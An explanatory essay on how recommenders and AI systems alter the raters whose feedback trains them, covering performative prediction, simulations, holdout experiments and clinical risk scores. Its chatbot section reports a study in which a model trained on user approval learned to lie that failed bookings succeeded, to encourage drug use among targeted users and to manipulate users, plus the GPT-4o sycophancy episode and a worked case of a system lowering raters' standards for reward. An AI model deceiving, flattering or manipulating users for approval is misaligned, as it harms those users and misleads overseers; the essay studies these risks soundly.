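Engineers can give old labels less weight instead of correcting them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, train language models on people's comparisons and multiply the weight of each comparison by a constant fraction for every step back in time. If the fraction were 0.9 and each step a month, a comparison would count 0.28 times as much as one made a year later. When preferences drifted, their method did better than methods that ignored dates, though the researchers simulated the drift, for example by switching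 between automated judges.

Discounting older labels makes sense if the labels should represent current preferences. It would be a poor way to remove a recommender's influence, because the newest labels come from people who have used the recommender the longest. It also gives the least weight to labels from before launch, which are the only ones the recommender cannot have affected.

### What fixed items leave unknown

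Fixed items measure change only from the first time people rate them. Suppose a film service launched in 2020, when subscribers would have given a certain film 4 stars. By 2024 the recommender has made them stricter, so they give it 3.6. The service starts using fixed items that year. By 2026 the film's rating has fallen to 3.3, because the recommender has lowered it by another 0.1 and a rival service has lowered it by 0.2.

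The ratings of the service's fixed items fall by 0.3 stars. Adding 0.3 to the 2026 ratings correctly returns them to the 2024 standard, but the recommender had already influenced that standard for four years. Without the recommender, subscribers in 2026 would have given the film 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 stars, which is higher than both the raw rating of 3.3 and the corrected rating of 3.6.

Having people rate the film before launch would solve only part of the problem. The service would know that the film's rating had fallen by 0.7 stars since 2020, but it would still have to compare people whom the recommender had influenced to different degrees in order to learn that 0.5 stars of the fall came from the recommender and 0.2 from its rival.

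## Working out what repeated retraining does to the errors

When a service retrains on distorted ratings, the error can shrink with each retraining, settle at some size or keep growing, depending on how people respond to the new predictions.

### Retraining on Ana's ratings

Suppose Ana watches one slow drama between each retraining and the next, and would give each drama 3 stars if nothing influenced her. The service shows her its predicted rating as she rates, and each retraining sets the next prediction equal to her last rating. Real recommenders learn from many people at once, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

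With anchoring alone and the pull of 0.35 from the joke experiment, a prediction that is *e* stars too high leads Ana to enter 3 + 0.35*e*, which becomes the next prediction. Each retraining therefore multiplies the error by 0.35, so a first prediction of 4 leads to predictions of 3.35, 3.12 and 3.04. Any pull between 0 and 1 shrinks the error toward zero, but a stronger pull takes longer. At 0.9, the service would need 22 retrainings to bring a one-star error below 0.1.

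Selection can add a new error with each retraining. Suppose most of the people who rate slow dramas are fans of them, and this raises each new prediction for Ana by 0.2 stars. An error of *e* now becomes 0.35*e* + 0.2. It stops changing when *e* = 0.35*e* + 0.2, which gives *e* = 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. The error settles there whether it starts at zero or at one star. Without anchoring it would settle at 0.2, so anchoring makes the error from selection about 50% larger. Further retraining won't reduce the error below 0.31 unless the selection bias is removed, in which case the error would shrink toward zero.

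This example leaves out the selection bias but supposes that Ana's taste also changes. After each rating, it moves 10% of the way towards the prediction she saw. (The 10% is invented, and estimating such a figure from real ratings is a separate problem.) If the prediction is *g* stars above her taste, she enters a rating 0.35*g* above her taste, which then rises by 0.1*g*. The next prediction is therefore 0.25*g* above her new taste.

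| Round | Prediction | Ana's taste | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| Eventually | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.13 |

Ana's taste moves by 0.1 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + …) = 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13 stars. The model ends up predicting her taste exactly, and her ratings are sincere, but the model has changed her taste. If it had started by predicting 2, her taste and the prediction would have converged at 2.87. If her taste moved before she rated, the total shift would be slightly larger, at 0.15 stars.

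In this example, retraining limits the model's influence by replacing the wrong prediction. If the service never retrained, it would keep predicting 4 and her taste would eventually move the whole star. If each new prediction were the average of the old prediction and the new rating, her taste would move by 0.24. Removing the anchoring would still leave a shift of 0.09.

The selection bias and the change in taste are worse together. The prediction settles about 0.27 stars (0.2/0.75) above Ana's taste, and her taste follows it upwards by 0.027 stars at every retraining. With monthly retraining, that is about 0.3 stars a year until she reaches the top of the scale. An engineer who compared predictions with ratings would see a steady error of 0.17 stars and no drift, even though the error grows every month when measured against the 3 stars she would have given without the service.

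### When retraining settles down

These loops are examples of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write *θ* for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Retraining picks whichever model best fits the data from the last deployment. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit for the data its own deployment produces. The stable prediction for Ana is 3 with anchoring alone and 3.31 with the selection bias added.

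The researchers prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model.
- *γ*, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. If *γ* is above zero, one model is clearly best for any given data.
- *β*, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data changes.

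Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the process converges if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*. In Ana's case with anchoring alone, if the loss is half the squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 1 and *ε* is the pull of 0.35, so the theorem gives the same factor of 0.35 as the arithmetic above.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, as if viewers rejected whatever the service expected them to like. The retrained model then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the loss has no curvature, and retraining never settles however weakly the model affects the data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. Neural networks, which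 many recommenders use, do not generally have a strongly convex loss, so the theorem does not cover them, though they may still settle in practice.

Even a loop that converges is harder to measure than a single model, because each round inherits the sampling errors of earlier rounds. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, found that ordinary confidence regions can miss the stable point much more often than they should. If the pull is 0.35 and each round's average rating has a standard error of *s*, the predictions eventually vary around the stable point with a standard deviation of *s*/√(1 − 0.35²), only about 7% more than *s*. With a pull of 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 times *s*.

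### Why a stable model can still be a poor one

A stable model fits the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to films. Suppose a viewer who saw no predictions would give a thumbs-up to 70% of dramas and 30% of thrillers. For a drama, the actual chance of a thumbs-up rises by two percentage points for every ten by which the service's predicted chance exceeds 50%. For a thriller, it falls by two points for every ten by which the predicted chance is below 50%.

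The stable prediction for dramas is 75%, because displaying it makes the actual chance 75%. Predicting 83% would raise the actual chance only to 77%, so the prediction would be more than six points too high. Its average squared error would still be slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because moving the actual chance further from 50% makes the viewer easier to predict. In general, if the unaffected chance is *μ* above a half and the influence is *ε*, the stable prediction is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) above a half and the one with the lowest average squared error is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) above a half.

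Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under conditions on the loss, stable models lie close to the most accurate ones when the model affects the data only weakly. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it is little evidence that the labels still represent the judgement the service wanted, since the most accurate model may be the one that has influenced people more.

The theory has two further limits for judging labels. First, it assumes that deploying the same model at different times produces the same data. This is reasonable for anchoring but not for taste, because Ana gives one rating when shown a prediction of 3.13 before her taste has moved and a different one afterwards. Once taste can move, any prediction that matches her taste is stable, including the 2.87 she would have reached from a different start. Stability therefore can't show what her taste would be without the service. Second,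 *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework compares deployed models with one another and has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it doesn't define the effect of having a recommender at all.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Simulations can follow many users and realistic algorithms through the loop, but the programmer has to decide how the users behave. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave 100 simulated users tastes that never change. Ten new items arrive each round, and each user picks an item they have not had before. Users judge an item by multiplying the value they expect from it by a factor for its place in the list, which is *n*<sup>−0.8</sup> for the *n*th item. An item in tenth place therefore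 counts for 16% of its expected value, so an item with an expected value of 0.05 in first place beats one with 0.3 in tenth.

The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. They either trained a recommender once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it in every round after the first ten. To measure homogenisation, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They compared this overlap with the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender.

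When a recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated retraining, all four common recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did. Users' choices kept overlapping more without a matching gain in utility, the value users got from those choices. Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. A recommender that misjudges someone's unusual taste could cause both, so this doesn't prove that becoming alike caused the loss.

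Tastes are fixed in the simulation, so it shows that selection alone can produce this effect. But the effect relies on users favouring the top of the list, because if they ignored the order, their choices would not depend on the recommender and there would be no loop. The researchers say their results held for other versions of the position factor, though these presumably also favoured the top. They also assumed that users already know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender can tell such users little, so it has more room to distort their choices than to improve them. Real viewers know less about an unseen film, so a real recommender might do them more good. The researchers also briefly tried weighting the data and found that it could raise utility and reduce homogenisation at the same time.

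Problems can also arise when users see one item at a time instead of a list. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items, with one recommendation per user in each round. Users accepted or declined each item with a probability that did not depend on earlier rounds. When the recommender always offered the item it predicted the user was most likely to accept, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. Occasionally offering a random item made popularity more stable and the model more accurate.

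The problem here is that the model learns too little about items it rarely offers. However, each user eventually receives every item once, so these items mostly just take longer to reach the users who would like them. On a real service with millions of items, they might never reach those users.

### Simulated users whose tastes change

The results are more extreme when the simulated user's interests can grow without limit. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) models one user with a separate interest score for each item. Each score starts between −1 and 1, and the user is more likely than not to respond well to an item with a positive score. A good response raises the score by up to 0.01, and a bad one lowers it by the same amount. Under the paper's definition, a feedback loop exists if the scores move infinitely far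 from where they started.

Random noise in the user's interest slowed this growth but did not stop it. Occasional resets did stop it. In a reset, the user loses interest in an item and its score returns to a new random starting value. If this happens with probability *q* at each step, the expected score stays below the average step size times (1/*q* − 1). The average step is 0.005, so a 1% chance of a reset keeps the expected score below about 0.5, at which the user responds well 62% of the time. A 0.1% chance raises the limit to about 5, at which the user responds well 99% of the time.

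But this result depends mostly on how the model assumes users behave. Once a score is positive, good responses become more likely than bad ones, and each good response raises the score again. The loop appeared even when the recommender chose items at random, though more slowly. Ana's taste in the earlier example moves towards a prediction and stops when it gets there, so it can't keep growing like this unless something else keeps raising the prediction. A service would need to find out whether its users get bored, and how often, before applying either model to them.

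Real data can make a simulation's starting point more realistic. Barlacchi and colleagues began with the histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners, then simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders that retrained every month. They varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100%. The adoption rate is the chance that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently.

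The Gini coefficient, used here to measure diversity, is 0 if all items have equal shares of consumption and approaches 1 if a few items have almost all of it. On Amazon, with one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient for all customers together rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. With three of the recommenders, full adoption more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, and with one recommender it fell slightly.

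At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly than those with lower rates, but individual consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory.

That conclusion seems too strong. Individual diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where users never followed a recommendation. These users draw 40% of the items they consider from things they have bought or played before and another 40% from the most popular items, which could narrow their choices without any recommendations. The fall over time therefore can't be attributed to the recommender. Comparing adoption rates at the same date isolates the recommender's effect better, and on Last.fm that comparison suggests it made individual listening more even than it would otherwise have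 been. Some of this change did not come from discovering new artists, though, because SpectralCF mostly redistributed plays among artists the listener already knew.

### The incentive to make raters easier to please

Everything described so far can happen in a system trained only to predict ratings. Training doesn't reward such a system for getting high ratings, because a correct prediction of 2 counts as much as a correct prediction of 5. That changes when engineers use the ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

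What a recommender learns then depends on how many future ratings its training counts, as it did for the system that gained by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Suppose Ana gives 3.5 stars to each film that a service normally recommends. She would give a mediocre film only 2, but it would lower her standard, and she would then give every later film 3.9. A system trained to maximise only the next rating will avoid the mediocre film. Over five films, though, the usual choices would total 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 stars, while starting with the mediocre one would total 2 + 4 × 3.9 = 17.6. A system trained to maximise the five-film total would learn to show her the mediocre film first, provided its training explored that option.

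Optimizing only for the next rating does not fully protect against this, because it can still reward clickbait or flattery. Engineers also reintroduce the long horizon if they test several versions for a year and keep the one with the best ratings.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when language models learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, they collected conversations between a chatbot and users simulated by other language models, trained the chatbot on the ratings, and used the new version in the next round. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

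Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them. It gave the other users suitable advice, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem.

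Adding safety examples to the training data did little to fix the problem, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often failed to distinguish the harmful chatbots from the original.

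In these experiments, the system mostly exploits raters without changing them, over one or two exchanges. The closest it comes to changing them is with users who are unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. The chatbot learned to play down the risks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated it more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and still expect better methods to make long horizons more dangerous. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't support it. How often real people reward harmful answers is also unknown, because language models supplied the ratings.

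A related failure occurred in a real service in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed.

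The tests before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI measured that group's reaction partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users tended to reward flattery, their ratings would have favoured the update in both training and testing, even if the model had not changed anyone's taste.

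An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help if people enjoy flattery at first and later regret it. But it could also reward a model for making people like flattery, since those users would report high satisfaction. To tell these cases apart, the company could ask users of the new model and a comparable group who hadn't used it to rate the same saved answers. If the users rated flattering answers higher than the other group did, the model would probably have changed its raters' preferences.

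## Comparing raters the system has reached with raters it has not

Asking a chatbot's users and non-users to rate the same answers shows the chatbot's effect only if the two groups would have rated alike without the chatbot, and often they wouldn't have. People who choose a flattering chatbot may have liked flattery already, and people who ignore a film service's recommendations may be harder to please.

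A randomised holdout solves this by assigning new subscribers at random, either to the recommender or to the holdout, so a person's taste and strictness don't affect which group they join. With enough people, the groups start out nearly alike, even in ways that nobody measured. Outside events reach both groups, so if their ratings of the same film later differ by more than chance would explain, the recommender caused the difference.

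### Setting up the comparison

The service should assign people to the holdout when they join, before they see any recommendations. If it instead switched off the recommender for Ana, who has used it for a year, she would bring her stricter standard into the holdout. Comparing her with people who kept the recommender would show how fast its effect fades, but would understate the total effect.

People in the holdout still need a way to find films. They could get an alphabetical list, a random selection or an editor's picks, and the measured effect is relative to whichever one they get. A list of the most popular films is a poor choice, because the recommender's users largely decide what is popular.

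Standards and tastes may take months to move, so the two groups have to stay separate for at least that long. Both groups then rate the same films on the same screen, which shows no predictions, so neither the recommender's choice of films nor anchoring on its predictions can produce a difference. The films should be new to everyone, such as a few unreleased short films, because the recommender's users are more likely to have seen the ones it favours.

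Any remaining difference comes from the raters' standard or their taste. Including several kinds of film helps separate the two, as it does with fixed items, because a stricter standard usually lowers the scores of every kind, while a change in taste affects the scores of only some.

### How many raters

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 stars and the service wants to detect a difference of 0.05 stars. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Each group then needs

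*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.1²/0.05² ≈ 7,600 raters,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting half the difference would take four times as many.

The figure of 7,600 raters per group assumes that each person rates one film. If each rates ten, the number could fall to about 2,100, assuming that a fifth of the variance in ratings comes from some people scoring higher than others in general and the rest varies independently from film to film. Adjusting for a rating that everyone gives on joining would cut 7,600 to about 4,900, if those early ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones.

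The groups don't have to be the same size. A service with millions of subscribers could recruit ten times as many raters from the recommender's users as from the holdout, and would then need only about 4,200 in the holdout. These counts all refer to people who actually rate, so if half of them no longer answer after a year, the service has to assign twice as many at the start.

### Experiments that measured a change in people

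Google's search advertising group had a similar problem with clicks. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied whether the ads people see now affect how willing they are to click on ads later. They call a fall in that willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why a long A/B test, which randomly assigns users to version A or version B of a page, isn't enough to measure how the users themselves change. A new version changes clicks immediately, and this immediate effect is often much larger than the effect of any change in the users. It also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, so a small drift in it can completely hide the change in users. They found it basically impossible to remove this variation with a statistical model.

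After a treatment that usually lasted about three months, the researchers gave both groups the same version of the page, so any difference between the groups during this "post-period" must have come from what they saw earlier. The researchers also gave both groups the same version before the treatment, to check that the randomisation had worked.

A film service could do the same. Suppose the recommender's users rate films 0.25 stars higher than the holdout group while they can see its predictions, and 0.10 stars higher once the service hides the predictions from everyone. Then showing the predictions caused 0.15 stars of the original gap, and a change in the raters caused the other 0.10. The service should collect the second set of ratings promptly, because the change may start to fade as soon as the treatment ends.

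A post-period gives no results until the treatment is over. To follow the change as it happened, Hohnhold and his co-authors picked a fresh set of people each day from a large pool who normally saw version A, and showed them version B for that day only. They compared these people with others who had been seeing B for weeks. Both groups saw the same page that day, so a difference in clicks reflected their histories. A film service could invite a few members of its holdout each week to rate films on the screen that ordinary users see, choosing different people each time so that nobody gets much exposure.

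Across ten changes to Google's advertisements, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off, following roughly exponential curves with a common rate. Researchers can use such a curve to estimate the final effect before it is reached. If ratings make a tenth of their remaining change each week, they have made 72% of the total change after 12 weeks, so a change of 0.10 stars measured then implies a final change of about 0.14 stars. A service would have to check whether film ratings follow such a curve.

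The experiments identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. People who delete their cookies drop out of the experiment, so those who remain for three months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the quality of the advertisements reliably predicted which way people's behaviour changed, and there is no reason why quality should predict a fault in the cookies. The argument is good, and Google trusted the results enough to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years. But clicks are not judgements, and people may have stopped noticing the advertisements without thinking any worse of them.

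In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured judgements directly. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

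Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the network. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when they worked alone. When they worked with the network, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave those first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same set, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied its answer. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's hardly changed, going from 50.6% to 51.5%.

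Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far the bias would grow. How much the network adds to the bias also depends on the task. This network had to choose one answer for each set, and when the researchers trained it on random labels of which 53% were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. A recommender that predicts an average rating doesn't have to choose one answer, so it wouldn't necessarily exaggerate a small bias.

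A later experiment had a clearer control group. Participants looked at photographs of six people and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. Some then viewed pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, 85% of which showed white men. When they repeated the task, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. Another group viewed abstract patterns instead and chose white men 27.3% of the time, down from 28.4%. The difference between the two changes gives an effect of about 7 percentage points. Nobody tested how long the effect lasted, so these results are good evidence that a system can change how people judge things it hasn't commented on, but weak evidence about raters who have used one for a year.

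People were also poor at noticing the influence. In a task where they estimated the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm made them more accurate and a biased one made them more biased, to about the same degree, but they reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. A service therefore can't replace a holdout by asking its raters whether the system has affected them.

Chatbots may change their raters as well. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in, preference for and dependence on an AI system. These are attitudes to the system, so they don't show whether its users also came to rate flattery from any source more highly.

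### How a holdout stops being unaffected

Suppose a recommender raises its users' ratings by 0.30 stars, and 40% of that effect leaks into the holdout. The holdout's ratings rise by 0.12, so the comparison shows a difference of only 0.18. The service can recover the true effect by dividing 0.18 by 0.6, provided it knows how much leaked. If it knows only that the leak was between 20% and 60%, the true effect could be anything from 0.23 to 0.45 stars.

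Leaks also make small effects harder to detect. With a 40% leak, a real effect of 0.05 stars produces a difference of 0.03 stars, and detecting that takes about 21,000 raters per group instead of 7,600.

When a company tests two recommenders at once, it often trains both on data from all users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. Suppose one recommender often suggests new films, which produces data on which ones people like. A recommender that rarely suggests new films but trains on the same data benefits too, so it looks better in the test than it would if the company used it for everyone. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, sharing data exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations, by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases.

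The researchers compared several remedies using a simple model of how one user's data affects another's recommendations. Suppose moving everyone to a new recommender would raise ratings by 0.20 stars purely because it collects more useful data, and that the data is equally useful to the old recommender. With half the users on each:

| Design | How much of the 0.20 stars the test misses |
|---|---|
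| Both recommenders train on all the data | 0.20 |
| Each trains only on its own users' data | 0.10 |
| Whole clusters of similar users get the same recommender, and a fifth of the influence crosses clusters | 0.04 |

Separate training still misses half the gain because each recommender learns from half as much data. Clusters work well here because little influence passes between them. In the simulations, where the clusters were less clearly separated, clustering removed less of the bias than separating the data did. Dividing both the users and the films between the groups removed the most bias, but it leaves each recommender with fewer films to offer.

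Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a test in which a company gave whole countries either the old version of its large commercial recommender or a new one that promoted recently published items. People in countries that kept the old version also consumed more of these items if their country's tastes overlapped heavily with those of countries that had the new one. A leak through the training data would produce this pattern, but countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends. The researchers say their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous.

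A holdout whose members see a random or hand-picked list avoids this problem because no model chooses what they see. The problem returns if they get an older recommender that the service keeps retraining on everyone's ratings. Training that recommender only on the holdout's ratings would prevent this, but the comparison would then measure the difference between two recommenders, and neither group's ratings would be free of a recommender's influence.

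The recommender can influence people in the holdout through people they know. Ana's brother may be in the holdout, but he watches what she suggests and hears her complaints. The service can reduce this influence by assigning whole households or towns to the same group. This makes the comparison less precise, because people in the same town resemble each other and each additional rater there adds less information. With 100 raters per town and a correlation of only 0.02 between ratings from the same town, the service would need about three times as many raters to match the precision of assigning people individually.

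A holdout removes only this service's influence. If rival services have already made everyone 0.2 stars stricter, that shift affects both groups equally and doesn't appear in the difference between them. It is a worse problem if people in the holdout find their plain list so dull that they spend more time on a rival service. The rival then influences them more than it influences the recommender's users, so the difference between the groups no longer measures this recommender's effect alone.

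The holdout's duller list may also drive people away, which can bias the comparison. Suppose the recommender has no effect on anyone's ratings, and both groups would give a film 3.0 stars on average. A fifth of the holdout cancels, and those people would have given the film an average of 2.6. The rest of the holdout gives it 3.1. If nobody leaves the other group, the recommender appears to have made its users 0.1 stars stricter. To correct for this, the service can compare everyone it originally assigned, which means paying people who have cancelled to come back and rate a few films. If it can't reach some of them, it can at least report how much the result would change if they were all very strict or very lenient.

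A standing holdout can last for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a set of slides on a nine-year experiment, describes a group of Facebook users who don't receive the changes the company tests, so that it can measure the cumulative effect of those changes. The researchers used this group to study advertising. But a group without advertisements presumably still sees a ranked feed, so researchers could not use it to learn how people judge posts that no recommender has chosen.

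### Holdouts for clinical risk scores

Hospitals meet the same difficulty when they update a risk score, a formula that predicts a patient's chance of a bad outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score for emergency hospital admissions. The score shows that a certain drug increases the risk, so doctors take high-scoring patients off it, and fewer of them end up in hospital. An analyst then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, which make the drug look safer than it is. If doctors trust the new score, they will leave the next patients on the drug.

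Under anchoring, the error shrank smoothly for Ana because a high predicted rating pulls her rating up. It doesn't here, because a high predicted risk leads doctors to bring the risk down. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment, and each point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to lower the actual risk by 0.8 points.

| Version of the score | Predicted risk | Risk after doctors respond |
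|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | 42% | 16% |
| 4 | 16% | 37% |
| Eventually | 28% | 28% |

If each point of the score lowered the risk by a full point, the score would alternate between 50% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that, in their model, repeated refitting can either settle or end up alternating between two values. Settling isn't much better for the patient, because an accurate, stable score of 28% leads to far milder treatment than an untreated risk of 50% calls for.

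In their model, a better fitting method can also produce a score that performs worse in use, because doctors have been responding to the previous score. A hospital that compared only observed performance might reject the better method.

One remedy they suggest is a holdout. For a random set of patients, nobody calculates the score, doctors treat them as they would have done before it existed, and analysts fit the next version to those patients alone. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large this set should be. If *N* patients arrive while a score is in use and *n* of them are in the holdout, the expected number of bad outcomes is

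*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *k*₁ is the risk per patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the risk per patient with a score fitted to *n* people. A larger holdout leaves more patients without a score but gives the others a better one. If the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the best *n* grows with the square root of *N*, so a hospital system with four times as many patients needs only twice the holdout.

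The researchers applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin makes it less likely but carries a slight risk, so doctors want to give it only to women likely to need it. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438, and another gave 13,313. The expected numbers of cases were 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters. The researchers recommend erring on the large side, because the number of cases rises faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large. They didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients, so a hospital should repeat the calculation on its own records.

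Doctors can contaminate this kind of holdout. After using the score, they may learn which patients it rates as high-risk and treat similar patients in the holdout as high-risk too. Where it is ethical, having some doctors see only holdout patients would prevent this.

Women in the holdout go without the score so that it is more accurate for everyone else. By the paper's figures, this raises a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia from about 2.0% to between 2.2% and 2.4%, or roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among 10,271 women. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout is worse, because the score then becomes inaccurate for all 400,000 women, whereas a holdout confines the harm to a small group. They accept that some conditions are too serious to leave even one patient without a score, and that hospitals must then use a less accurate one. A holdout is easier to defend for a condition like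 tooth decay, where ordinary practice already works fairly well.

This reply shows that a holdout can reduce the total number of cases, but not why these particular women should bear the extra risk. Random selection at least gives everyone the same chance of bearing it, and a hospital could randomise only among women who consent. The result would then strictly apply only to people willing to take part, which is a reasonable limitation.

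The ethical objection is weak for a film service, since people in the holdout lose some convenience and the service can tell them about the holdout and pay them. But the service can't fit its recommender entirely to the holdout, as a hospital can with its next score, which predicts from facts such as age and blood pressure. The recommender needs Ana's own ratings to predict what she will like, and she isn't in the holdout. The holdout's ratings can show that people like her now score slow dramas 0.3 stars higher because of the service, but not whether Ana's own scores have moved by 0.3, by 0.6 or not at all.

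### Substitutes for a randomised holdout

A service that never set up a holdout may still be able to compare people with different amounts of exposure.

Newcomers are the easiest raters to find whom the system has not yet reached. If people who joined this week give a film 3.2 stars and people who joined two years ago give it 3.0, the recommender may have made the older group 0.2 stars stricter. The gap could also arise because the older group includes only those who stayed, or because the service now attracts a different kind of person. Newcomers on Chatbot Arena became harsher over time too, with later arrivals harsher from their first vote. Newcomers are therefore useful for measuring changes that come from outside the system, as long as the same kind of person keeps joining.

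Staggered launches are better if the service chooses the order at random. Suppose one region gets the recommender in January and another in July. By the end of June, ratings of fixed items have fallen by 0.25 stars in the first region and 0.10 in the second, which suggests the recommender lowered ratings by 0.15 stars. With only two regions, a local event could account for the whole difference, so the service needs many regions. It also needs to keep data from the early regions out of what the later ones see. The comparison ends when the last region gets the recommender, so a six-month rollout can't measure effects that take two years to appear.

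An outage is a natural experiment, an event that changes people's exposure without anyone having planned a study. If the recommender fails for an evening, people choose and rate films without it. This can reveal the immediate effects of the display and the choice of films, but not lasting changes such as Ana's stricter standard, which persist through the outage. Deliberately switching the system on and off has the same weakness. Brennan and colleagues note that in such "switchback" experiments, the effects of one period carry over into the next. A researcher studying lasting changes in raters needs to measure that carryover, but the design hides it.

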